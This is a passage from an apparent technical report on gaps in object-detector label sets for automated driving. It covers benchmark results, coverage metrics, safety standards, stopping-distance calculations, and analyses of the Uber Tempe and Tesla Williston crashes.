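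The ratio is often much worse than five to one. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) counts the labels in a large set of driving images. The 17,467 daytime city training images contain 207,394 cars, trucks and buses but only 2,240 riders, or about 93 vehicles per rider. The night-time highway images have 41,870 vehicles and 58 riders, or about 720 vehicles per rider. A developer can show the rare images more often or give the rare class more weight in the loss, but neither method adds variety to a set of only 58 riders.

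Distance makes the problem worse because distant objects cover few pixels. The finest feature grid in many YOLO models has one cell for every 8 × 8 pixels, so a motorcycle 12 pixels wide covers one or two cells. Small errors in position also reduce IoU more for small boxes. If a box 12 pixels wide and high is shifted 3 pixels sideways, its IoU is 108 / 180 = 0.60, below the 0.7 needed for a positive example. The same error on a 120-pixel box leaves an IoU of 0.95. Small objects therefore tend to supply fewer positive examples per label. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) similarly found that two detectors rarely predicted small boxes for pedestrians in KITTI because the training data contained few small pedestrians.

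A car in front can hide a motorcycle's wheels and engine and leave only the rider's head and shoulders visible, which look much like a pedestrian's. A detector trained on a dataset that labels riders and motorcycles separately must then distinguish the rider from a pedestrian by the upper body alone. In the daytime city images above, other people outnumber riders by about 21 to one, so the detector will tend to classify an ambiguous upper body as a pedestrian.

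A vague class name can also leave objects unlabelled. *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (2025) tested models that label images automatically, and some of them produced no labels for BDD100K's "rider" class. A detector trained on those labels would learn to treat riders as background, even though "rider" is on its list of classes.

Li and colleagues trained a YOLO-based detector on part of PAVE, their collection of drives in production cars, and tested it on another part. These are its AP scores for each class at an IoU threshold of 0.75.

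| Class | AP at IoU 0.75 |
|---|---|
| Car | 0.418 |
| Truck | 0.358 |
| Bicycle | 0.314 |
| Bus | 0.297 |
| Motorcycle | 0.272 |

Motorcycles score about a third lower than cars. Li and colleagues attribute the weaker results for motorcycles and bicycles mainly to long range and partial occlusion. Size can't be the whole explanation, since buses are the largest vehicles in the table and score below bicycles. Rarity may contribute, but the scores alone don't separate its effect from that of distance. The strict threshold also penalises small objects, because a 3-pixel error that barely matters for a large box would make a 12-pixel box count as a miss. The detector may therefore detect more motorcycles than its score of 0.272 reflects, but place their boxes too loosely to pass.

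### The objection that the features survive

Training a detector not to report cones does not erase the features that respond to them. A network that has learned edges, stripes and colours from millions of images will still respond to an orange cone with white bands, even if its last layer suppresses that response. If the response does survive, saying that the detector has learned to ignore cones overstates how much it has lost.

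Good evidence supports this objection. *Detecting the unknown in Object Detection* (2022) relies on the first stage of Faster R-CNN still finding unlabelled objects in the background with high confidence, and labels those objects as an "unknown" class. The 2017 work on unlabelled video went further. It grouped objects by appearance without anyone naming them, and one group turned out to be traffic cones. A detector trained on these groups could find cones, though less reliably than cars or pedestrians.

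In *Losing the name before the box*, Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested how well detectors still locate objects that are missing from the labels used in fine-tuning. They took detectors trained on the COCO classes, fine-tuned them on small datasets with 22 classes, and tested them on COCO objects outside those classes. For each object, they checked whether any of the detector's top 300 candidate boxes overlapped it with an IoU of at least 0.5, ignoring the boxes' class names and scores.

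| Detector | Objects covered before | After fine-tuning on first dataset | After fine-tuning on second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 95.1% | 85.1% | 78.7% |
| YOLOX | 92.1% | 82.3% | 74.1% |
| RF-DETR | 98.5% | 97.2% | 92.6% |

They could also test naming in OWLv2, an open-vocabulary detector that still accepts the omitted names as text. Its coverage fell from 98.0% to 78.0%, while its AP on the omitted classes fell from 55.6 to 7.2. OWLv2 lost most of its ability to name the objects, even though it still drew most of the boxes.

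Bui and colleagues also found that learning to treat unlabelled objects as background explained only a minority of the lost coverage. Much of the rest came from the detectors ranking the right boxes too low or placing them less accurately. However, their fine-tuning sets had only 247 images each. A large driving dataset full of unlabelled motorcycles would repeat that training far more often, so it could account for a larger share of the loss. Coverage of classes the detectors had never learned rose slightly after fine-tuning. A COCO model's weak response to cones, which COCO doesn't label, may therefore survive further training better than its response to motorcycles.

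Features that survive training help a developer who later adds a cone class, because the new output can use them. They help a car on the road only if an existing output uses them. *Opportunistic Collaborative Planning with Large Vision Model Guided Control* (2025) used a driving simulator to test a detector that can flag unknown objects. The detector found 89% of objects from classes it had trained on and 61% of objects from six classes left out of training. Bunel and colleagues' best detector found only 10% of the unknown objects in real photographs from CODA. It found 11% in their own simulated scenes, where only about one in six of its "unknown" reports was correct.

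## How gaps in coverage are measured

Mean average precision (mAP) ignores objects outside the label set, so a detector isn't penalized for leaving out a class and can even score higher without it. Suppose two detectors do equally well on cars, pedestrians and motorcycles, but only detector A has a class for traffic cones. If A's average precision on cones is below its mean for the other three classes, A will have a lower mAP than the detector that has no class for cones.

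| Class | AP of detector A | AP of detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Pedestrian | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Motorcycle | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Traffic cone | 0.30 | no class |
| mAP over the detector's own classes | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| mAP over all four, with an absent class as 0 | 0.60 | 0.525 |

Detector B gets the higher mAP because it isn't scored on cones, the hardest class. Giving it a zero for cones reverses the ranking, but testers can do that only if they have images with labelled cones and have already decided that cones should be one of the classes tested.

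### Checking the label set against the road

The simplest check is an audit of the label set. The developer lists the objects a car may encounter and notes whether each has its own class, shares one with something else or has none. Of the seven kinds of object in the earlier table of datasets, BDD100K has separate classes for two (motorcycles and riders) and Argoverse 2 for five. In a careful audit, the developer also counts the labelled examples in each class, because a few dozen are not enough to cover it adequately.

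Bunel and colleagues suggest that the list of objects a detector should recognize include anything that moves by its own decisions, is somewhere vehicles can drive, or tells drivers about traffic rules. By this definition, a ball counts when it rolls across the road but not when it is on a balcony. A traffic cone qualifies both as an obstacle and as a source of information about traffic rules.

An audit gives a fallen ladder the same weight as a pedestrian. Exposure-weighted recall corrects for this by weighting each kind of object by how often the car meets it:

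R = Σ w_k r_k

Here w_k is the share of all encounters that involve objects of kind k, and r_k is the recall for that kind. The shares add up to 1. If the label set has no class for kind k and nothing else in the car detects those objects, r_k is 0. The figures below are illustrative.

| Object | Recall | Share of encounters, ordinary city route | Share of encounters, route with road works |
|---|---|---|---|
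| Car | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Pedestrian | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Motorcycle | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Traffic cone | 0 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| Exposure-weighted recall | | 0.89 | 0.53 |

The same detector scores well on one route and poorly on the other. Even with perfect recall for the other three classes, its score could not exceed 0.95 on the city route or 0.57 at the road works. If lidar detected 90% of the cones as unnamed obstacles, r_k for cones would be 0.90 for the whole car but still 0 for the camera detector.

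Exposure weights can also hide a serious weakness. Motorcycles make up only 3% of encounters on the city route, so missing every one would lower a detector's total by just 0.02. Developers can publish the recall for each class next to the total, or multiply each weight by the harm they expect from a miss, although harm is much harder to estimate than frequency.

### Ignoring names and counting wrong ones

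Class-agnostic recall is the share of objects that the detector puts a box around, whatever label it assigns them. If a detector trained on COCO labels a cone as a fire hydrant, the cone still counts as found. Li and colleagues use this measure in CODA, their collection of unusual road objects, because they consider it more important to detect an obstacle than to identify it.

A detector can raise its recall by drawing more boxes. In one set of tests, the detector RetinaNet drew an average of 86 boxes per image and had a recall of 11.9%, while Cascade R-CNN drew 21 and had 8.3%. With a limit of ten boxes per image, their recall was almost equal, at 5.4% and 5.5%. Extra boxes don't always help, though. The first stage of Faster R-CNN, used on its own, drew about 1,000 boxes per image but reached only 8.1%.

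Open-set measures look at what a detector does with objects outside its label set, which researchers call unknown objects. Zhang, Lu and Betz (2026), in *Beyond Known Objects*, use two of them. Absolute open-set error counts the unknown objects that the detector reports under a known name. Wilderness impact compares such reports with the detector's other output:

WI = FP_u / (TP_k + FP_k)

Wilderness impact is FP_u / (TP_k + FP_k), where FP_u is the number of unknown objects reported as known ones, and TP_k and FP_k are the numbers of correct and false reports for the known classes. Testers calculate it at the confidence threshold where recall on known classes is 0.8. A detector that makes 800 correct and 200 false reports of known classes, and also reports 50 unknown objects as known ones, has a wilderness impact of 50 / 1,000, or 5%.

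These measures can give different results for the same output. The table shows how each one treats a traffic cone when the label set has no cone class.

| Measure | Detector reports nothing | Detector reports "fire hydrant" | Detector reports "unknown object" |
|---|---|---|---|
| mAP over listed classes | no effect | false report of a fire hydrant | no effect |
| Class-agnostic recall | miss | found | found |
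| Recall of unknown objects | miss | miss | found |
| Absolute open-set error | no effect | one more error | no effect |
| Wilderness impact | no effect | rises | no effect |

A detector that ignores every unknown object would make no open-set errors, so the error count means little without recall. For example, in Bunel and colleagues' tests on CODA, ORE, a detector designed to flag unknown objects, made 431 open-set errors and found 3% of the unknown objects. Their own modified Faster R-CNN made 2,339 errors but found 10%. In their simulated scenes, ORE made more errors than the modified detector, 195 compared with 30.

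The test images need complete labels too. Zhang and colleagues examined COCO-Mixed, an existing test set with 433 labelled unknown objects, and found that its annotators had left out valid objects, including traffic cones. They relabelled it and released the result as COCO-Open, with 1,853 unknown objects in 890 images. A detector called CAT found 15.9% of the unknown objects under the old labels but only 9.6% under the new ones. Its open-set errors rose from 1,343 to 4,131. That is more than the number of unknown objects, so the count must include several boxes on the same object.

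Zhang and colleagues got much better results by adding a small scoring module to a detector already trained on COCO. The detector found 39.2% of the unknown objects in COCO-Open and made 308 open-set errors. It still missed about three in five of the objects, even though the images were ordinary photographs rather than difficult road scenes.

### Weighting objects by danger

A motorcycle about to cross the car's path matters more than a distant car driving away, but ordinary recall counts them equally. *Evaluating Object (Mis)Detection From a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (Ceccarelli and Montecchi, 2023) gives each object a criticality between 0 and 1, based on its current distance, how close it will come if neither vehicle changes velocity, and how soon it will reach that closest point.

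Each of these quantities, x, has a limit, Z, chosen by the tester, and gets a score of 1 − x²/Z², or 0 beyond the limit. The three scores combine into the criticality κ:

κ = 1 − (1 − κ_d)(1 − κ_r)(1 − κ_t)

Suppose the limits are 30 metres for current distance, 10 metres for closest approach and 8 seconds for the time until closest approach. A motorcycle is 15 metres away and will pass within 2 metres of the car in 2 seconds. Its scores are 0.75, 0.96 and 0.94, which give a criticality of almost 1. Two other cars are driving away, so only their current distance counts. They are 24 and 27 metres away, which gives them criticalities of 0.36 and 0.19.

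Safety-weighted recall is the total criticality of the objects found divided by the total criticality of all objects. In a scene with two cars (combined criticality 0.55) and a motorcycle (criticality 1.0), a detector that finds only the cars has an ordinary recall of 0.67 and a safety-weighted recall of 0.55 / 1.55 = 0.35. One that finds only the motorcycle has an ordinary recall of 0.33 and a safety-weighted recall of 0.65. These figures assume that the detector estimates positions and speeds correctly, because the full formula uses the detector's estimates in the numerator and the true values in the denominator.

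Ceccarelli and Montecchi also weight precision in this way, so that a false report of an object directly ahead counts more than one far off to the side. They combined the two measures into a critical average precision and used it to rank nine detectors on cars in nuScenes, with 1,500 combinations of limits. The ranking differed from the one based on ordinary average precision (AP) for 567 combinations when a detection had to be within 0.5 metres of the car's true position, and for 1,425 when it had to be within 4 metres. A developer who picks a detector by AP alone may therefore not get the one that is best at finding the most dangerous cars.

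The formula also has weaknesses. One high score is enough to make the criticality high, so a parked car 2 metres away counts almost as much as one on a collision course. The rankings depend on the limits, which Ceccarelli and Montecchi say developers should set according to the intended use. If nobody labelled the cones in the test images, a missed cone adds nothing to the numerator or denominator, however dangerous it was.

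### Estimating how many kinds nobody has listed

All these measures need a list of objects or a set of labelled images, and both can omit things nobody thought of. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, can be used to estimate how often such things will turn up. If N observations include N1 kinds seen exactly once, the probability that the next observation is of a new kind is about N1/N.

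Suppose a test fleet records 2,000 encounters with objects blocking its lane. Most involve common objects such as cones, boxes and branches, but 18 kinds of object appear only once, including a sofa, a canoe and a goat. The estimated chance that the next encounter involves a new kind of object is 18 / 2,000 = 0.9%, or about one in 111. A fleet with 100 such encounters a day would meet almost one new kind of object a day on average.

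If a kind of object appears with probability p at each encounter, the chance of seeing it exactly once in N encounters is Np(1 − p)^(N−1). Summing over all kinds gives the expected value of N1, the number of kinds seen exactly once, and dividing by N leaves the sum of p(1 − p)^(N−1). Each term is the probability that a kind does not appear in N − 1 encounters and then appears in the next one.

This estimate works only if the encounters are independent and come from the same conditions as future driving. A row of 20 cones should count as one encounter. If 1,000 of the fleet's encounters were rows like that and someone counted each cone separately, N would be 21,000 and the estimate would fall below 0.09%, even though the roads hadn't changed. Researchers also can't use a log from Phoenix to predict how often a car in Dhaka will meet an unfamiliar vehicle.

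The estimate depends on how finely objects are divided into kinds. If annotators put 15 of the 18 single objects under "debris", N1 drops to 3 and the estimate to 0.15%. The log must also come from people or sensors that can detect objects without a predefined class, because a closed-vocabulary detector can't report a new kind. Even a sound estimate gives only the frequency of new kinds, not whether the next one will be a plastic bag or a concrete block.

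### CODA and the result for ORE

CODA, which Li and colleagues released in 2022, was an early large test of detectors on unusual objects in real traffic. It contains 5,937 labelled objects in 34 classes, and more than 90% of the objects belong to classes that common driving benchmarks leave out. Its 1,500 scenes include 1,057 from ONCE, 309 from KITTI and 134 from nuScenes. About 9% of the scenes are at night and 4% in rain.

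An object qualified if it blocked or was about to block the car's path, and if it was either of an uncommon class or an unusual example of a common one. For KITTI and nuScenes, the researchers started from uncommon objects that annotators had already marked. ONCE has about a million scenes, so they built an automatic filter for it:

1. The software removed lidar points at ground level and grouped the rest into clusters, each a possible object.
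2. It projected the clusters onto the camera image as boxes and discarded those that mostly covered background, such as buildings and vegetation.
3. It ran an ordinary detector and discarded boxes that matched a common object.

This removed nearly 90% of the scenes. Annotators then checked the rest, corrected the boxes and named the objects, and two others verified each annotator's work. About 0.1% of the original million scenes remained.

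The CODA researchers tested detectors trained on three driving datasets, SODA10M, BDD100K and Waymo Open. Their main score was mean average recall, which averages recall over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. They avoided average precision because CODA labels only the difficult objects, so a correctly detected ordinary car would count as a false positive.

The best standard detector, a RetinaNet trained on BDD100K, had a recall of 12.8% on CODA, compared with 40.4% on BDD100K's own images. With the looser requirement of an IoU of 0.5, it found 23.2% of CODA's objects. Detectors trained on BDD100K generally did best, and Li and colleagues attribute this to BDD100K having the longest class list of the three training datasets.

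ORE, the open-world detector, can also output "unknown". During training, it treats regions that look like objects but match no label as examples of unknown objects. Its recall on CODA was 8.3% overall, 18.5% for common classes and only 3.4% for the novel classes it was designed to handle. The Faster R-CNN it was based on, trained on the same dataset, had slightly lower recall overall (6.8%) but higher recall for common classes (23.9%).

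The filter for ONCE discarded objects that a working detector could already recognise, so the remaining ones were hard by design. The lidar filter also favoured objects that stand up from the ground. Because of this selection, RetinaNet's recall of 12.8% on CODA as a whole, and 10.2% on the ONCE scenes, doesn't mean that detectors miss 87% of objects on the road.

Li and colleagues also tested their filter as a detector, using the KITTI scenes because the filter hadn't been used to choose them. At an IoU of 0.5, it found 44.9% of the large unusual objects, compared with 8.3% for Faster R-CNN. The filter, which combined camera and lidar data and didn't need to name the objects, thus detected much of what the camera detector missed.

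### Newer models and tests

Scores on CODA have risen a great deal since 2022, mostly through models that combine images and language. *Training-Free Open-Ended Object Detection and Segmentation via Attention as Prompts* (Lin, Wang and Tang, 2024) introduces one such system, VL-SAM, and compares it with earlier models. In VL-SAM, a vision-language model lists the objects it recognises in the image, and a separate model, SAM, outlines them.

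| Model | Mean average recall on CODA | Recall at IoU 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ORE | 8.3% | 16.4% |
| Grounding DINO (open-vocabulary) | 12.6% | 21.7% |
| RetinaNet trained on BDD100K | 12.8% | 23.2% |
| YOLO-World (open-vocabulary) | 16.1% | 26.2% |
| LLaVA-Grounding | 18.4% | 30.5% |
| VL-SAM | 40.1% | 90.1% |
| SAM given the true boxes | 54.1% | 94.1% |

VL-SAM found nine in ten objects at the looser threshold, so most of CODA's objects are recognisable from a camera image. But the researchers ran it on each image whole and in four quarters, and used ten different questions to draw out more objects. Without the quarters and the extra questions, its mean average recall was 14.1%. Recall doesn't count false reports, and the researchers acknowledge that VL-SAM is slow and sometimes reports objects that aren't there. Adding a language model doesn't always help much. In *MR-MLLM* (2024), it raised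 the recall of a DETR detector on CODA's unusual objects from 5.5% to 7.6%.

*VL-SAM-v3* (2026) reports an AP of 41.9 on rare classes in LVIS, a dataset of general photographs, up from 23.4 for the original VL-SAM. With the newer SAM3, AP rose to 54.0. None of these models received a list of classes to look for. The gain suggests that the newer versions would also do better on road objects, but LVIS doesn't test objects seen from a moving car.

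*Towards Safe Mobility* (2026) tests vision-language models on CODA-LM, which uses CODA's images but scores models on written scene descriptions and driving advice. A model can score well without placing an accurate box around any object, so the scores can't be compared with recall.

CODA has grown to 9,768 images and 43 classes, according to *SearchAD* (2026). *OpenAD* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger successor that covers 206 classes in 2,000 scenes from five driving datasets. Its unusual objects include motorcycles under rain covers, open manholes and tangled wires. The researchers used a vision-language model to search for scenes because lidar can miss cables and nails on the road.

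OpenAD records, for each object, which of the five datasets include its class in their training labels. Testers can therefore calculate recall separately for classes that were in a detector's training labels and classes that were not. To count as correct, a prediction must be in the right place and have roughly the right meaning. The scoring software compares the predicted name with the annotator's, so a synonym can pass but a fire hydrant should not pass as a cone. Xia and colleagues found that general open-world models were better than specialised driving detectors at handling unusual objects but worse at handling common ones.

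*COOOL* (2024), a benchmark of hazards outside the usual label sets, also tests whether a system can tell which objects matter. Entrants have to work out from video when the driver began to react, which object was the hazard and what it was.

*WayPOP* (Mohan, Luz and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these tests, deals with CODA's incomplete labels by inserting about 670 different 3D models of unusual objects into real Waymo recordings. The researchers adjusted the models' lighting and hid them behind traffic where necessary. Because they know where every inserted object is, they can score false reports as well as misses.

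The best method for unknown objects, PoDS, scored 34.6 out of 100 on panoptic quality, which combines how many objects a model finds, how many it reports falsely and how well it outlines them. It scored 79.8 for its outlines but only 43.4 for finding the right objects. Four of the five open-vocabulary models scored 1.0 or less on unknown objects when prompted with general terms such as "debris" and "road hazard". The inserted objects never move, and some overlap other road users unrealistically, so scores on real hazards may differ.

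Researchers disagree about which errors to prioritise. CODA scores detectors on recall alone. Bunel and colleagues argue that precision matters more for a camera detector in an automated vehicle, because other sensors can detect what it misses, while many false reports would cause the control software to discount its output. They therefore added a check for whether an object stands on a drivable surface. In simulation, this raised the precision of "unknown" reports by five percentage points, to 21%, and lowered recall by one point. The argument for precision is weaker for a car with only cameras, which has less protection against a miss.

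### Motorcycles as deliberate unknowns

The BDD-Anomaly benchmark tests whether a model marks objects as anomalous when their class was absent from its training images. It excludes BDD100K images containing motorcycles or trains from the training set, then tests the model on those objects. The first version has 361 test images. A later version has 810 and also excludes bicycles.

This design gives testers reliable labels for objects that the model has never seen. The labels mark pixels, so the test measures whether the model assigns higher anomaly scores to motorcycle pixels than to road or car pixels. A model can pass without separating two motorcycles parked side by side, which an object detector would need to do.

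Motorcycles were deliberately left out of training for BDD-Anomaly, so a poor score on it is not evidence that ordinary detectors can't recognise them. A good score also doesn't show that a model would notice a cone or a mattress. *SearchAD* criticises the common practice of reusing motorcycles and bicycles as "rare" classes because it limits the variety of objects in such tests.

### What the safety standards require

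Three published standards deal with gaps of this kind, but none lists road objects or sets a minimum recall. ISO 21448 (2022), *Safety of the Intended Functionality*, covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design isn't good enough, such as when a camera functions perfectly but has no class for an overturned lorry. The standard applies to both driver assistance and automated driving.

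ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers must reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones, for example through analysis, simulation and road tests. If an audit shows that the label set has no class for cones, road works become a known hazardous scenario, and the developer can add the class, rely on another sensor or restrict where the system operates. The developer must also argue that the risk from scenarios still unknown is acceptably low. Under the standard, the developer sets and justifies the target for that risk and decides how much testing is needed to show that the system meets it.

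ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), *Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, extends this work to machine-learning components in road vehicles. It requires developers to derive dataset requirements from the system's safety requirements, look for shortcomings in the data, such as a missing or rare class, and keep monitoring the system after release. It doesn't specify how many motorcycles a dataset needs or which of the measures above to use.

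UL 4600, first published in 2020, is for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe, and an independent assessment of that case. The developer must also define the categories of things the vehicle recognises and show that they cover its operating conditions acceptably. The standard lists many hazards and pitfalls to consider, which makes it harder to overlook an object.

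Under UL 4600, the developer defines what "acceptable" means and the assessor can challenge that definition. Two companies could therefore follow the standard with different object lists and recall targets, and an outsider could not compare their coverage unless both companies published their lists and targets.

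## From a missed object to a collision

A car doesn't necessarily hit an object that its detector misses. Between the camera and the brakes, the software also follows objects over time, compares data from different sensors, predicts movement and plans a path. Each of these stages can recover a missed object, or lose one that the detector found.

| Stage | What can recover the object | What can lose it |
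|---|---|---|
| Detector | a closer or clearer view | no class for the object, or a score below the threshold |
| Tracking over several frames | remembering an object through frames where the detector misses it | requiring several detections before accepting an object |
| Fusion with other sensors | a lidar or radar return from the same place | a rule that both sensors must agree |
| Prediction | a forecast based on how the object has moved | a forecast based on the wrong class |
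| Planning | slowing down for anything unexplained | ignoring an object that seems harmless or out of the way |
| Braking | braking hard even when it is too late to stop | waiting to rule out a false alarm |

Some newer systems replace several of these stages with one large neural network, which makes it harder to trace where an object was lost.

### How much road a car needs to stop

A late detection can be almost as bad as a miss. If a car travels at speed v, takes time t to react and then brakes at a constant rate a, its stopping distance is:

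d = vt + v² / 2a

At 70 km/h (19.4 m/s), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of 7 m/s², the car needs about 37 metres to stop. It travels 9.7 metres before it starts to slow and 27 metres while braking.

If the software first registers a stationary object at 25 metres, the car has only 15.3 metres left when braking begins. Its speed at impact is √(v² − 2a × 15.3), or 12.8 metres per second, which is about 46 km/h. The same calculation gives these results for other distances:

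| Distance when the car registers the object | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| 37 m | no impact |
| 35 m | 18 km/h |
| 30 m | 35 km/h |
| 25 m | 46 km/h |
| 20 m | 55 km/h |
| 10 m | 70 km/h |

At 70 km/h, the car covers 12 metres in 0.6 seconds, and that distance is the difference between a safe stop and an impact at 46 km/h. On a slippery road that allowed braking of only 4 m/s², it would need 57 metres to stop.

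### Why extra frames don't help with an absent class

A car gets many chances to detect an object as it approaches. Suppose its software processes ten frames a second and a motorcycle stopped in the lane comes into view at 60 metres. The car then has about 12 frames before it reaches the 37-metre point. If the detector finds the motorcycle in 60% of frames, and errors in different frames are independent, the chance of missing it in all 12 is 0.4¹², or about 1 in 60,000. Even if the tracker requires three detections before it accepts an object, the chance of getting fewer than three is only 0.3%.

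A detector with no traffic cone class cannot correctly detect a cone in any frame. It is therefore certain to miss the cone 12 times in a row, and a faster camera would not change that.

Errors on labelled classes aren't fully independent either, because consecutive frames show the same motorcycle in the same light from nearly the same angle. An average recall of 60% could mean that the detector finds two thirds of motorcycles in 90% of frames and never finds the rest. About 33% of motorcycles would then go undetected after 12 frames. The share missed in all n frames is the average of (1 − r)ⁿ over all motorcycles, where r is each one's recall. A few motorcycles with very low recall can account for most of this average.

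Approaching the object does help if the detector missed it because it was too small in the image. Halving the distance doubles the object's width in pixels, so a motorcycle that is too small to detect at 60 metres may be detectable at 30. By then, the car in the example can at best slow to 35 km/h before it hits the motorcycle.

The detector may also assign an object with no class of its own to different wrong classes in different frames. These detections can still be enough for the car to brake if later stages of the system match them to the same object.

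### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was a Volvo with Uber's own lidar, radar and cameras, and an operator sat behind the wheel. It was travelling at about 71 km/h, close to the speed in the example above.

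The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away. The software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", but it never labelled her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | staying still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | staying still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
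| 3.8 to 2.7 | switching between vehicle and other | switching between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | bicycle | staying still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | other | staying still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

Each time the class changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was moving sideways towards the car's lane. When a class lasted long enough for a new forecast, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. The design also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

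The software assumed that "other" objects were stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. Treating an object as stationary works for a traffic cone but not for a person walking. At 1.5 seconds before the collision, the software planned to steer to the right of the woman as if she were standing still. By 1.2 seconds, she had moved too far for that plan to work.

The car was then about 22 metres away, and the software detected an emergency. But Uber had programmed it to hold back hard braking for one second, in case the hazard was a false alarm or the operator took over. It didn't alert the operator when this second began. After that second, the software still couldn't avoid the collision within its braking limits, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually instead of braking hard. The car hit her at 63 km/h.

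Uber's software could brake at up to 7 m/s², but could increase its braking by only 5 m/s² each second, so reaching full braking would have taken 1.4 seconds. Given the recorded speed and distance, even immediate braking within those limits would have reduced the impact speed only to about 56 km/h. Uber later raised the permitted rate of increase to 20 m/s² per second, according to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. That change alone would have reduced the impact speed to about 37 km/h.

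The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She had been streaming a television show on her phone, and an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. The NTSB also criticised Uber for failing to manage the known limits of its software and for switching off Volvo's own collision warning and AEB during tests. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, those systems avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. In the 17 cases, slowing the car also gave the pedestrian time to walk clear, which a cone or a stopped motorcycle could not do.

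After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changed. It then ran the recorded sensor data through the new version, which identified the woman as a pedestrian at 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber had made other changes too, so this test doesn't isolate the benefit of keeping the history.

The software in the Tempe car had a pedestrian class, so a missing label was not the problem. The crash is evidence that lidar and early detection don't prevent a collision if later stages of the software depend on classifying the object correctly. In an earlier incident, an Uber test car struck a bent bollard that stuck out into its lane, but the NTSB doesn't say how the software classified it.

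### When two sensors have to agree

A second sensor can make up for a camera's miss only if the software will act on that sensor alone. Suppose a camera detects 90% of the objects in its label set and none outside it, while a radar detects 80% of objects in either group. The camera gives a false alarm in 1% of situations and the radar in 2%. If their errors are independent, the combined rates of missed objects and false alarms depend heavily on the rule for combining the two sensors.

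| Rule for braking | Known objects detected | Objects of an absent class detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 90% | 0% | 1% |
| Camera and radar must agree | 72% | 0% | 0.02% |
| Either one is enough | 98% | 80% | 3% |

Requiring agreement nearly eliminates false alarms, but it also makes the radar useless for anything the camera can't recognise.

Tesla used such a rule in the Model S that crashed near Williston, Florida, in May 2016. The car was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when it drove into the side of a lorry crossing the highway, killing the Tesla's driver. According to *ODI Resume* (2017), the crash report by the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the AEB system needed the camera and radar to agree before it braked. The camera software relied on a large dataset of rear views of vehicles,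 in which the side of a trailer was not a "true" target. Engineers had designed the radar to detect vehicles travelling in the same direction as the car.

The lorry should have been visible to the driver for at least seven seconds, or about 230 metres at the speed set on the cruise control. NHTSA found no defect. None of the manufacturers and suppliers it surveyed had then designed AEB to brake for crossing traffic, and Autopilot required the driver's full attention. NHTSA's account links a fatal crash to a gap in a production car's training data, but it doesn't show that filling the gap would have prevented the crash, because the radar would also have had to confirm the lorry.

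Radar has particular trouble with stationary objects. It measures how quickly the distance to an object is changing. If a car is travelling at 70 km/h, a stopped motorcycle, an overhead sign and a metal drain cover straight ahead all get closer at about 70 km/h. Many car radars also measure direction too coarsely to tell them apart. A beam 4 degrees wide spans about 4 metres at 60 metres ahead, wider than most traffic lanes. Designers have often dealt with this by filtering out reflections from stationary objects, which can remove the motorcycle along with the drain cover. Plastic cones are even harder to detect because they reflect radio waves weakly.

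### The dispute over camera-only driving

Lambert (2026) notes in *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night* that Tesla removed radar from its cars in 2021. The company's chief executive, Elon Musk, argues that people drive using only their eyesight, so cars should be able to drive using only cameras. Musk has also called lidar a "fool's errand", according to an Associated Press report published by KQED in October 2024.

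Cost is another argument for using only cameras. Tesla promotes the lower production cost of its camera-only Cybercab, according to *L'approche hétérodoxe d'Elon Musk en matière de robotaxis mise à l'épreuve*. In *特斯拉被困纯视觉* ("Tesla trapped by pure vision"), a commentary critical of Tesla, Eastland (2026) counts eight cameras on the company's robotaxi. Waymo's sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, six radars and four lidars. Eastland also writes that Tesla hopes to gain an advantage from data collected by millions of customers' cars, which could include many rare objects.

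A camera-based network can also learn to estimate occupancy, meaning which parts of the space around the car contain something solid. Tesla has presented a network that does this. In principle, it could detect a cone as an obstacle without having a cone class.

Learned occupancy still needs a usable image. Lambert reports that Musk has attributed the nighttime limits on Tesla's robotaxi to pets that are hard to see. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" driver assistance, covering about 2.4 million cars, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. Opening the investigation did not establish that the lack of other sensors caused the crashes.

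Prior (2026) reports in *Waymo CEO Challenges Tesla's Camera-Only Autonomous Driving Strategy* that Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, has publicly questioned whether camera-only driverless cars are viable. Waymo and Tesla both have a commercial interest in the answer. Eastland puts Tesla's fleet in June 2026 at about 20 robotaxis without safety staff, compared with about 4,000 Waymo vehicles in commercial service. Tesla's cars show that driverless operation with cameras alone is possible in some conditions, but there are too few of them to usefully compare rates of rare crashes. Even a US track test of cars with different sensors can't fully isolate the effect of the sensors, because the cars' software differs too.

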